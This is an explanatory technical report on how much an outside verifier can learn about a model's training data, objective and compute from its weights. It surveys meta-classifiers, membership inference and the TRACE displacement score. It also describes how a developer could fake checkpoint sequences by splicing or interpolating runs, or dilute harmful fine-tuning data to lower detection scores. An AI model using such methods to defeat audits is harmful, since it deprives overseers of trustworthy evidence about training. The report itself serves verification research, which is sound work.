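# What a third party can and cannot learn about a training run from a model's weights

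## What would a verifier want to know about a training run, and what could it examine?

A language model consists of a very large list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn one text into another. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights or those of an existing model and adjusts them thousands or millions of times, using one batch of data after another. The developer may later make claims about which data went in, what the model had to learn, and how much computing the run took. A verifier is an outside party that checks such claims without relying on the developer's word. This report covers how much a verifier can learn when the developer provides only the weights.

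A developer might hand over 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive points in the run, and declare that the model never saw a certain collection of working software exploits. The verifier can run each model and subtract any one set of weights from another, but it cannot look up what data the model was trained on between checkpoints. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a small language model, GPT-2 with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. Each step used 491,520 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the model trained on about 490 million tokens between one checkpoint and the next. A thousand exploits of 500 tokens each would make up about a thousandth of those tokens.

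Berghoff (2020) wrote in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* that, in general, the state of a trained network permits no reliable conclusions about what happened in training. More recent experiments suggest this is too pessimistic for some properties of a run and about right for others. To see which, it helps to start with what one step of training does.

### One step of training

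Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write the step as a rule f that takes in the current weights θ, the optimizer state s and a batch of data d, and returns new weights and a new state:

(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = f(θₜ, sₜ, dₜ)

Inside f, the program runs the model on the batch and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly at its task. It then computes the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The size of the adjustment depends on the optimizer state, the running averages and counters that the program stores alongside the weights.

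The next step of training can depend on the optimizer's state as well as on the weights and the batch. Suppose an optimizer keeps a running total v of past gradients. At each step it replaces v with 0.9v + g, where g is the current gradient, and then lowers the weight by 0.1v. Two runs both have a weight of 1 and compute a gradient of 2 from the same batch. If v was 0 in the first run and 10 in the second, the weight goes to 0.8 in the first and −0.1 in the second. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, therefore wants the optimizer state saved with each checkpoint when a run uses an optimizer such as Adam, which keeps averages of this kind. Here, "checkpoint" will mean the weights only, since a developer can easily supply either the weights or the optimizer state without the other.

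The ordered sequence of checkpoints from a run is its weight trajectory. In practice it is a sparse sample of the path the weights took. The displacement is the difference between a checkpoint's weights and those of an earlier reference checkpoint, and it equals the sum of all the updates in between:

θ₁₀₀₀ − θ₀ = (θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₁) + … + (θ₁₀₀₀ − θ₉₉₉)

The subtraction yields the total. It does not yield the thousand terms.

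A training record gives a fuller account. It contains the data in the order it was used, the code, the settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints said to have produced the model. With a complete record, a verifier could in principle repeat the entire run and compare the result with the model. Choi and colleagues rule this out as a routine check, because a government that repeated every run would spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

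### What a developer may claim

Some claims that seem to be about training are actually about the model. Shavit's list of things a verifier might establish includes the model's score on agreed capability tests, which the verifier can check just by running the tests. The rest of his list concerns the training run: the amount of computing, the kind of data, and the share of steps that used reinforcement learning. The model's behaviour is weak evidence about these. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses the access auditors need, points out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, the settings and the learning algorithm. Inferring the data from a model is no more reliable than predicting the model from its data.

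A developer may claim that certain data went into training or that certain data stayed out, and the second claim asserts more. Developers make the first claim when they want credit for using the data, for instance examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. In its weakest form, that claim is true if a single training step used the data. A claim of exclusion covers every batch of every step, so one batch in an 18,000-step run can falsify it. It also requires a definition of the excluded data, which developers seldom supply. If the claim is that exploits were excluded, for example, the definition should settle whether a paraphrase of an exploit counts, and whether text that another model wrote after training on the exploits does.

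The objective is what the training rewards the model for doing, and it can differ while the inputs stay the same. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, built pairs of training runs with the same harmful prompts, harmless examples, data order and random seed. One run in each pair trained the model to comply with the harmful prompts, and the other trained it to refuse them. A verifier that knew only the prompts could not tell which of the two models was the dangerous one.

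Claims about method mostly concern fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (the "SFT" of that title), the developer supplies the answers and the model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. The distinction also matters to a verifier because much of the training data in reinforcement learning is created during the run, so the developer cannot declare it beforehand.

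The amount of computing is the number of arithmetic operations the run used. Shavit puts it at 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He treats this number as a rough indicator of capability, which is why rules on training may refer to it.

The last claim is that nothing undeclared happened. Liu and Sharma want to exclude undeclared updates within a disclosed run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study of how states could check one another's compliance, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also want to exclude undeclared runs, on known or hidden computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of the leading AI companies, uses the term "completeness problem" for the task of confirming that nothing material is missing. Weights are close to useless for excluding undeclared runs, because studying one model's weights cannot rule out that the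 developer trained a second model and kept it secret.

### What the verifier may have in hand

"Black-box" access means that the verifier sends inputs and sees outputs, but the meaning of "white-box" access varies between papers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses it for access to the weights, activations and gradients, and puts code and data in a separate category, "outside-the-box". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts source code and training procedure as white-box but typically not the data, while *Frontier AI Auditing* includes the data too. These differences are critical for claims about training, so the levels below are defined by what the developer supplies.

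| Level of access | What the verifier holds | What it can now do | Weights alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Answers to its own queries | Measure behaviour on inputs it chooses | No, less than that |
| Final weights | One finished checkpoint | Read activations, analyse the weights, fine-tune the model further | Yes |
| Final weights with a trusted reference | The finished checkpoint and a starting checkpoint of independently established identity | Compute the displacement | Yes |
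| Checkpoint sequence | Ordered checkpoints from the run | Compare neighbouring checkpoints and date changes to an interval | Yes |
| Sequence with data, code and optimizer state | The training record and the saved optimizer states | Match data to intervals, re-run chosen stretches | No |
| Records committed during the run | All of this, with cryptographic fingerprints published as training went on | Check that nobody rewrote the record afterwards | No |

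"Weights alone" means that the developer provides only the weights, but the verifier can still use its own resources. It can run the model to get outputs and activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. It can also train its own models for comparison. Bao and colleagues use "weights-only" more narrowly, for an audit that never runs the model under examination, but their method still requires a trusted base model and a bank of comparison models. Using four to eight comparison models per training objective works nearly as well as using the full bank of sixteen.

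A trusted reference is a checkpoint that the verifier has independent reason to trust, for example because it downloaded the base model from the original publisher. The first checkpoint in a sequence supplied by the developer does not qualify just because it comes first. Looking random is not enough either. Choi and colleagues warn that an attacker can choose an initialisation that passes statistical tests of randomness but is close to the weights the attacker wants to end with.

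Verifiers often receive a fine-tuned model as an add-on to a base model, which serves as the reference. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small add-on to some of them. For each such matrix W, the add-on is (α/r)BA, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α is a scaling constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 65,536 at rank 8, the setting Bao and colleagues use by default. If the developer has named the right base model, the add-on is the displacement, so the verifier doesn't need to subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones.

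Outputs, activations and the finished weights are final-state evidence, meaning evidence computed from the model as it now stands. Training-time evidence consists of records fixed during the run, in a form that nobody can alter later without detection. A checkpoint sequence provided after the run falls between the two, because the verifier has only the developer's word that its files date from the run.

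### Scoring a detector

Most attempts to read a model's training history produce a score, usually from a probe, a simple measurement fitted to read one property from activations or weights. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) probe weights in *The Reference Matters*. They multiply one weight matrix by a small set of vectors and pass the results to a small network that predicts something about the model's training, such as which classes of image its fine-tuning data contained. They fit the vectors and the network together on many models whose training they know.

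A common measure of such detectors is the AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. On the matched pairs of compliance and refusal runs, Bao and colleagues report an average of 0.988 over four base models, which means the score puts a model trained to comply and one trained to refuse in the right order about 99 times in 100.

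However, ordering pairs is easier than judging a single model. To judge one model, a verifier has to choose a cut-off, and it will make errors on both sides of it. The false negative rate is the share of real violations that fall below the cut-off and pass, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that are flagged. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models did train on the forbidden exploits, and that the detector has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 18 of the 20, misses 2, and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 innocent models.

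A verifier checking a claim that certain data was left out of training should ask for the test's false negative rate, because it wants to draw a conclusion from finding nothing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains the problem in terms of statistical tests, which can reject their starting presumption but never significantly confirm it. If the verifier presumes that the developer is honest, finding nothing does not show that the presumption is true, and the developer does best by disclosing as little as possible. If the verifier presumes a violation, the developer has a reason to supply evidence. Which presumption to adopt is a legal and political choice, though presuming honesty seems hard to defend when the developer controls everything the verifier sees.

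### Correlated, identifiable, authentic

A high score shows that a feature of the weights correlates with a fact about training across some collection of models. Shin and colleagues predict the presence of image classes in the fine-tuning data with an accuracy between 79% and 97%, depending on the architecture. They measured this accuracy on a particular benchmark, and it may not hold for a model whose developer has read the paper and wants to defeat the probe.

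Identifiability is a stricter requirement. A property of a run is identifiable from evidence e if it has the same value in every run r for which E(r) = e, where E(r) is the evidence that run r leaves behind. The number of training steps is not identifiable from a single finished checkpoint. Choi and colleagues observe that a developer can claim the run began at the final weights and took zero steps, and the checkpoint is consistent with that claim. The remedy is to restrict which runs count as admissible. Shavit suggests that developers draw their initial weights from a known random number generator with a short seed, which the verifier can check later. Identifiability therefore depends both on the evidence and on what the verifier may assume about how runs begin and proceed. It also depends on how detailed the question is. A verifier might be able to recover the rough share of harmful examples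 in the training data but not whether the data included one particular document.

Both of these matters presuppose that the checkpoints came from the run in the way the developer describes. Choi and colleagues discuss two ways to fake a sequence of checkpoints. A developer can join the early checkpoints of run A to the late checkpoints of run B, which hides whatever run B trained on before the join. Because the join shows up as an unusually large jump in the weights, the developer can also smooth it over with invented checkpoints of the form aW_B + (1 − a)W_A, with a rising from 0 to 1. Berghoff describes a subtler fraud that uses only genuine checkpoints. The developer reports an ordinary number of steps between two of them when the real number was far larger and the extra steps used poisoned data.

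The developer might have taken the first nine of the 20 checkpoints from a clean run and the last eleven from a run in which the model encountered the exploits early on. The verifier could then check all 19 gaps with a flawless detector of what happened between two checkpoints and still not examine the part of training that introduced the exploits, because it came before the first checkpoint taken from the second run.

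## What does one finished checkpoint reveal about how it was trained?

A verifier with a single finished checkpoint cannot subtract one checkpoint from another, but it can still test whether models trained differently tend to end up with different weights. To do this, someone must train a large collection of models and record the training settings of each. They then fit a second program, often called a meta-classifier, to predict one of those settings from the weights, and test it on models they didn't use to fit it.

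### Learning from models with known settings

To study what weights reveal about training, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained about 16,000 small image classifiers, each with between 20,000 and 390,000 weights, and saved each one at 20 points during training. They chose each run's settings at random from five public image datasets, three optimizers, four activation functions (the simple function each artificial neuron applies to its input) and four initialization methods, which generate the starting weights. The batch size and several other settings also varied. About 13,000 runs also varied the architecture (the number and size of the layers), while the other 3,000 kept it fixed.

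A meta-classifier given all 92,868 weights of a fixed-architecture model predicted five of six training settings fairly accurately and did poorly only on batch size. Another was given just 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical model, and still performed well. Initialization was the easiest setting to predict from these fragments, followed by the activation function and the optimizer, while the dataset was harder.

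A much simpler classifier, given only summary statistics such as the mean and percentiles of each layer's weights, predicted the dataset, optimizer and activation function almost as accurately as the large one. Eilertsen and colleagues could also see which statistics it used. For the dataset, these came mostly from the first layer, whose filters detect edges and so depend on what the images look like. This makes it more believable that the classifier detected a real effect of training rather than an accident of the collection.

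The questions were easy, though. The five datasets included handwritten digits, house numbers, and photographs of animals and vehicles, which are much easier to tell apart than a collection of code with exploits and the same collection without them. Two of the four initialization methods were also crude. One set every weight to 0.1, and the other drew the weights from a very wide distribution. Both produced clearly worse networks than the other two methods, so a serious developer would be unlikely to use either.

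Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, tried to extract more information from a model's weights by first learning a general-purpose summary of them. They trained a network to compress the weights into a short vector from which it could rebuild them, and to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same model. They then fitted simple probes to the vector. The table shows their results on four public collections of image classifiers with 4,970 weights each. R² is the share of the variation in a setting that the prediction accounts for, so 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

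| Setting | Measure | Probe on the raw weights | Probe on the learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Accuracy | 86.9–89.8% | 87.2–90.1% |
| Initialization method | Accuracy | 91.0–95.7% | 80.6–86.7% |
| Optimizer | Accuracy | 72.5–79.9% | 66.4–73.0% |
| Passes through the data so far | R² | 0.23–0.27 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Learning rate (scales each adjustment) | R² | 0.25–0.34 | 0.37–0.49 |
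| Fraction of the dataset used | R² | 0.03–0.08 | 0.16–0.35 |

A verifier would care most about how long training lasted and how much data it used. The probes recovered training length only roughly and the amount of data hardly at all, even on tiny models from the same collection as their training examples.

The high scores for initialization are also partly an artefact of the shared random seed. All the networks in these collections started from the same seed, which Schürholt and colleagues warn can create shortcuts. On the handwritten-digit networks in the table, a probe on the raw weights identified the initialization method 94.6% of the time. On another collection of digit networks, where each configuration drew its own seed, a probe on the raw weights was right 38.3% of the time, and a probe on the learned vector 48.2%. The two collections differ in other ways, but the second is closer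 to a verifier's position, since a verifier usually doesn't know the developer's seed.

### Detecting private training

One claim about method has had a more direct test. Differential privacy is a guarantee that no single training example makes much difference to the result. Formally, if A is the training procedure and x and y are two datasets that differ in one example, then for every set O of possible models

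P[A(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(y) ∈ O]

and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. (In practice developers use a version that also allows a small probability of failure.) To get the guarantee, the developer limits how much each example can contribute to the gradient and adds random noise at every step. A hospital that buys a model trained on patient records would like to know that the developer really did this.

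*Can We Infer the Presence of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (Jiménez López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2023) describes detectors that use only seven summary statistics for each layer's weights and biases to tell whether a model was trained with differential privacy. The study used two collections of 80,000 small image classifiers, one for each of two architectures, and half of each collection was trained privately. On new models with the same architecture and dataset, the detectors were right between 99.5% and 99.8% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy ranged from 88% to 99.6% when the detector for the simpler architecture was tested on models trained on a different dataset, and from 71% to 88% when detectors were tested on the other architecture.

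This is the best result of its kind for a verifier, but it falls short of the certificate that Jiménez López and colleagues hope for. The detector does not estimate ε, which depends on the size of the dataset, the batch size, the number of steps and the amount of noise. Models with ε = 1 and ε = 10 both count as private, although the first guarantee allows a factor of about 2.7 between the two probabilities and the second a factor of about 22,000. The guarantee also has to cover every training step. The collections included no model trained with noise for most of the run and then without it on a few sensitive records, and it's not obvious that such a model's weight statistics would look different.

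### Why good scores do not carry over

Part of the difficulty is that very different lists of weights can describe the same network. Take a layer with two neurons that computes

3·max(0, 2x) + 5·max(0, x − 1)

If the neurons swap places, the output is the same for every x. But the incoming weights, which were 2 and 1, are now 1 and 2, and the outgoing weights, which were 3 and 5, are now 5 and 3. Schürholt and colleagues write the general case with a matrix P that reorders the neurons:

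W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) = (W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x + Pb₁)

Here W₁ and b₁ are the weights and biases going into the layer, W₂ holds the weights coming out of it, and σ is the activation function. A layer of N neurons has N! such orderings. The simpler of the two private-training architectures has a single layer of 128 neurons, so each network with that architecture has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ versions that behave identically.

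Two runs with different seeds can therefore learn much the same thing and store it in different places. A classifier that compares the 5,000th weight in each is comparing unrelated numbers. Networks that share a seed start with their neurons in the same places, which is probably why classifiers could infer so much from the raw weights in the shared-seed collections.

Researchers can work around this. Schürholt and colleagues trained on reordered copies of each model and found that their method did not generalise without these copies. The layer statistics used to detect private training don't change when neurons swap places, so reordering doesn't affect that detector, but its accuracy still fell on the other architecture.

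A harder problem is that a meta-classifier learns what is typical of the collection of models it was trained on. Schürholt and colleagues tested this with a predictor of the generalization gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. They scored it with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the predictor ranks all the models correctly and about 0 when the ranking is random. Using their learned vectors, the predictor scored between 0.35 and 0.56 on models trained on the same dataset, and between −0.04 and 0.39 on models trained on a different one.

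Most early weight readers could take only one architecture as input. *Set-based Neural Network Encoding Without Weight Tying* (Andreis, Bedionita and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that accepts more than one, and used it to rank models by test accuracy. Its rank correlation with the true order (Kendall's τ) was between 0.49 and 0.66 on an architecture it had not learned from, and between 0.33 and 0.46 on small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. These predictions do transfer between architectures, but a verifier can measure test accuracy far better by running the test, and it would be optimistic to assume that predictions of training settings transfer any better.

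For a frontier model, the verifier would have to extrapolate in this way, because it has no collection of frontier models with known training histories and can't realistically make one. Using Shavit's figure for GPT-3, training 10,000 models of that size would take more than 3 × 10²⁷ operations. The verifier also wouldn't know which training recipes to imitate, because it is trying to find out which one the developer used. Methods that subtract a known starting checkpoint need far fewer comparison models, but they only cover what happened after that checkpoint.

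### Asking a language model to read the weights

Large language models might help with this, since they already know a lot about how people train networks. In a technical report by Takehi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's weights and name the game the network had learned to play. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, examined how much such answers depend on the weights. He tested a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude received every weight as text, without the names of the dataset or its classes, and had no tools and no way to run the network.

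In one impressive deduction, Claude inferred from a single checkpoint that a network had trained for about three steps. Ahmed had stopped it after three. The clue was a running variance that the network stores in some of its layers. By default, this variance starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so after three steps it is about 0.9³ = 0.729 wherever the new data adds almost nothing. The clue fades as training continues, and after 50 steps the starting value contributes only about half a percent.

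Claude also recognised CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, in two networks, with 90% and 92% confidence. It noticed that the weights leading to outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 differed from the rest. In the usual order, those four classes are vehicles and the other six are animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one of these networks, moving the vehicles to 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left it just as accurate. Claude found the group in its new position but concluded that it matched the standard order, and described automobiles and trucks as deer and horses. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

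Claude did worse with less famous datasets. It guessed that all three networks trained on photographs of fast food had been trained on CIFAR-10. Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude said with 70% confidence that it had been trained on photographs of animals, and labeled its output for trees "frog". When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each layer, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though its confidence dropped to 45%.

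Ahmed concludes that a correct guess about the dataset may come from the interpreter's prior knowledge of popular datasets. An interpreter that answers "CIFAR-10" for every network with ten outputs and inputs of 32 by 32 pixels will be right about every CIFAR-10 network, but its answer gives no information beyond the network's shape. The weights did affect Claude's answer. Given the same wording and a network of the same shape, it described grayscale strokes when the network had learned Japanese characters. Most of the experiments were single runs, and working through 125,000 numbers without a calculator may be too much for any reader. An interpreter that can write and run code might do much better, but it would still need to pass tests like the renumbering one before a verifier relied on it.

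Ordinary meta-classifiers have a similar weakness. A meta-classifier trained to distinguish five datasets always outputs one of those five, even when the network it is classifying was trained on a sixth.

### Bringing candidate texts

The verifier can learn more if it already has the data it is worried about, because it can then look for signs that the model was trained on those particular texts. Researchers call this membership inference. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and training on a text raises that probability. If the model assigns a passage a much higher probability than one would expect, it may have been trained on it.

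A model can predict a text well without having trained on it, because some texts are easy to predict. A verifier with 1,000 known exploits could therefore compare how well the model predicts them with how well it predicts 1,000 newly written ones of the same kind. If the model predicts the old ones clearly better, it probably trained on some of them, or on pages that quoted them. The new exploits have to stay secret, because a developer that obtains them can train on them too and close the gap. Finding no gap is only weak evidence that the old exploits were absent, because the probability of a passage typically jumps when the model trains on it and then falls back as training continues.

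Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turned this forgetting into a test. (A palimpsest is a reused manuscript page on which older writing still shows.) If later texts leave a stronger trace than earlier ones, a finished model should on average give higher probabilities to texts that came later in its training. They take a sample of n training texts, where text xᵢ came at position tᵢ, and calculate

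φ = ρ( log μ(xᵢ), tᵢ )

where μ(xᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to the text and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings. Developers normally shuffle their data. A model that had nothing to do with this particular run can't have anything to do with its shuffle either, so its correlation should be zero apart from chance. That makes it possible to calculate an exact p-value, the probability of getting a correlation at least this large by chance, whatever the texts are about.

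The correlations are only between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large enough sample can detect them. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.16 over 10,000 texts, which is almost no evidence, and about 10⁻²³ over a million. Kuditipudi and colleagues also divide the model's probability for each text by an unrelated model's probability for the same text. This removes much of the variation in how predictable the texts are and cuts the number of queries needed roughly tenfold.

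The test was run on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models whose training order is available. The models had between 1 and 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting text than the models they started from, so erasing the trace seems to damage the model. The trace also survives a lot of further training. After its first pass through the data, one OLMo model trained on another 544 billion tokens, and the test still detected the order of the first pass with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰.

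The test also caught a false statement, apparently an honest mistake, about how a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was trained. According to the model's documentation, it had trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but its probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

The test needs the training texts in order and the probabilities the model gives them, but not the weights. Access to the model's outputs can be enough, since Kuditipudi and colleagues got low p-values even when they had to estimate those probabilities from its predicted tokens. A verifier who has the weights but no data can't run the test. Developers may refuse to hand over their data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only the order of a subset, such as the Wikipedia articles.

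However, the test is meant for an honest developer who suspects that somebody else is using its model. When a verifier uses the test, the developer is the suspect and also supplies the list of texts. A developer that writes the list after training can run the model on any texts it likes and order them from least to most probable, which will produce a strong correlation. The p-value is meaningful only if the developer shuffled the data at random and fixed the order before it had a model. The test also covers only the texts on the list, so a developer that trained on all of them in the stated order, and also on the exploits, would still pass.

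A verifier that gets a tiny p-value can therefore say that chance is a very poor explanation for the match between this model and this list of texts. The strength of the evidence from a meta-classifier depends on how closely the model resembles the collection. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer used private training, and the meta-classifier then classifies the model as private. If the meta-classifier is right 99.8% of the time on both private and ordinary models, the probability rises to 99%. If it is right 71% of the time, as in the worst case on an unfamiliar architecture, the probability rises to 38%. Jiménez López and colleagues left language models to future work, so the verifier doesn't know which accuracy to use for a frontier model.

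## What does the change from a known starting point reveal?

Developers often fine-tune a published model instead of training a new one from random weights. A verifier that has both models can subtract the published model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and study only what fine-tuning changed.

Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, showed that a common starting point can make it much easier to tell from models' weights what they were trained on. They trained two groups of 500 small image classifiers, each model on 25 image classes drawn at random from the same 50. In one group, every model started from its own random weights. In the other, all the models started from a single model that had made one pass through images of other classes. A linear classifier was then trained to predict from the weights which 25 classes each model had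 learned. It was right 84.4% of the time for models with the shared start and 50.2% of the time for the others, compared with 50% for guessing.

Adding data from models with other starting points made the classifier less accurate. When Horwitz and colleagues added 1,050 such models to the 350 they had been training it on, its accuracy on the original group fell from 84.4% to 72.4%.

### What subtraction removes

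Suppose that models A and B both start from the weights θ₀. Then

θ_A − θ_B = (θ₀ + Δ_A) − (θ₀ + Δ_B) = Δ_A − Δ_B

so the starting weights cancel and any difference between the models is a difference between their displacements. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, Shin and colleagues write the displacement after T steps as

Δ = −η [∇L(θ₀) + ∇L(θ₁) + … + ∇L(θ_T₋₁)]

where L is the loss on the model's own training task. At the first step, A and B compute their gradients at the same point, so the gradients can differ only because the data or the objective differs. After that, each gradient also depends on where the earlier steps took the model.

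Subtracting the starting weights is useful even though they cancel when one compares two models that share them, because they are usually much larger than the changes made in training. Suppose one weight starts at 0.5000 and ends at 0.5003 in model A and 0.4998 in model B. The final values differ by a tenth of a percent, while the changes, +0.0003 and −0.0002, have opposite signs. A probe that takes the final values as input has to learn to ignore the starting value of every weight.

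Shin and colleagues measured the benefit on image classifiers, each fine-tuned on 50 of 100 classes. For each class, a probe predicted whether the model had trained on it, so guessing would again be right 50% of the time. The table shows the probe's accuracy for four families of models. The last three share an architecture but had different pretraining.

| What the probe subtracts | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
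|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| A random matrix of the same overall size | 91.2% | 92.3% | 82.5% | 76.8% |
| The pretrained starting weights | 96.8% | 95.9% | 83.8% | 77.9% |
| A learned reference | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.2% | 79.1% |

Subtracting the starting weights removed almost two thirds of the errors on ResNet. It made no difference on DINO, and it's not clear why. The learned reference begins as the average of all the fine-tuned models used to fit the probe, then changes along with the probe. It can therefore also remove what those models have in common, such as a change that any training on small photographs would cause.

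Shin and colleagues also tried the learned reference on LoRA add-ons for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The add-ons came from a public benchmark assembled by Horwitz and colleagues, and each was trained on pictures of one kind of object. The probe picked the right kind out of 850 for 99.0% of the add-ons. It was right 98.5% of the time when choosing among 150 kinds absent from the models used to fit it.

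These results are impressive, but the tests favored the probe because each add-on had one subject and each classifier had trained on exactly half of the classes. A developer accused of training on exploits would probably have mixed a few of them into a large amount of other data.

### How TRACE scores an update

Bao and colleagues come closer to testing this with TRACE, a method that uses the displacement to judge whether fine-tuning taught a language model to comply with harmful requests.

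The verifier begins by fine-tuning copies of the base model itself, up to 16 for each of three objectives. One bank of models learns to comply with harmful requests, a second learns to refuse them, and a third learns ordinary chat, mathematics and programming. The verifier then averages the displacements in each bank. This gives a harmful reference μ_C, a refusing reference μ_S and a benign reference μ_B. It combines the last two into a single non-harmful reference:

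μ_N = ½(μ_S + μ_B)

To compare two displacements, TRACE multiplies the two changes to each weight and adds up the products:

K(i, j) = Σ ΔWᵢ · ΔWⱼ

This inner product is positive if the two models' weights tended to move in the same direction, negative if they tended to move in opposite directions, and close to zero if the movements were unrelated. With LoRA, the verifier can calculate it from the small matrices A and B without computing the full displacement.

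Next, TRACE looks for the mixture of the two references that comes closest to the unknown model's displacement:

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N, with γ_C ≥ 0 and γ_N ≥ 0

The best coefficients are the ones that minimise the squared distance between the two sides, and the inner products are enough to find them. The score is the harmful coefficient as a fraction of the total:

s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

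For example, suppose a model has only three weights, μ_C = (2, 1, 0) and μ_N = (0, 1, 2), and the unknown model's weights have changed by (0.8, 0.8, 2.0). The closest mixture is 0.3μ_C + 0.9μ_N = (0.6, 1.2, 1.8), so the score is 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. If longer training had moved every weight twice as far in the same direction, the coefficients would be 0.6 and 1.8 and the score would still be 0.25.

The mixture doesn't match the displacement exactly. The difference, (0.2, −0.4, 0.2), is at right angles to both references, so it doesn't affect the score, which would still be 0.25 if the difference were a hundred times larger. If the whole displacement were at right angles to both references, both coefficients would be zero and so would the score, the same score as for a model that had learned nothing harmful.

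### How well the score works

Bao and colleagues tried this on four base models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. They fine-tuned each one on sets of 100 examples, varying the share of harmful examples from 0% to 100% in 19 steps, with ten runs at each step. The rank correlation between that share and the score was between 0.986 and 0.992, so models trained on a larger share of harmful examples almost always scored higher.

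The score depends on how the model was trained to answer harmful prompts, not just on the presence of harmful subject matter. Within each matched pair of runs, only the answers to the harmful prompts differed. As the share of harmful prompts rose, the score went up for models that learned to comply and mostly went down for models that learned to refuse.

A simpler explanation would be that harmful training changes the weights more. The table compares TRACE with a detector that uses only the overall size of the displacement. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the four base models.

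| Share of harmful prompts | TRACE, complying vs benign | Size only, complying vs benign | TRACE, complying vs refusing | Size only, complying vs refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.500 | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.513 | 0.955 | 0.498 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.605 | 0.998 | 0.625 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 0.665 | 1.000 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.910 | 1.000 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

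The size of the change is a good signal when most of the data is harmful but useless when little of it is. TRACE does much better when the harmful share is low. In a run with 100 examples, 1% is a single example, although the model would see it about 16 times in 100 steps of 16 examples each. The perfect scores come from at most ten models of each kind per base model, so a verifier can't tell from them whether the false positive rate is one in 50 or one in 5,000.

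Bao and colleagues say explicitly that their score does not estimate the fraction of the data that was harmful. In the example above, if the verifier had trained its harmful reference models for longer and got μ_C = (4, 2, 0), the same unknown model would have had a harmful coefficient of 0.15 instead of 0.3 and a score of 0.14 instead of 0.25, even though the developer's data had not changed. In tests on a larger Qwen model with 14 billion weights, models trained on no harmful examples scored 0.103 on average, and models trained only on harmful examples scored 0.849. Changing the learning rate or the number of steps also shifts the scores, though it hardly changes their order.

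The score follows the share of harmful examples more closely than their number. Bao and colleagues varied the two separately, using sets of 50, 100 and 200 examples and always training for 100 steps. The share alone explained 92% to 97% of the variation in the score, compared with 61% to 76% for the number alone. A developer can therefore lower the score by adding harmless data, which is a problem for a verifier worried about a fixed collection of exploits. For example, adding 900 harmless examples to a set of 100 that contains ten harmful ones cuts the harmful share from 10% to 1%. Even when the fine-tuning set had 10,000 varied examples, though, the score still put models in nearly the right order on the two base models tested.

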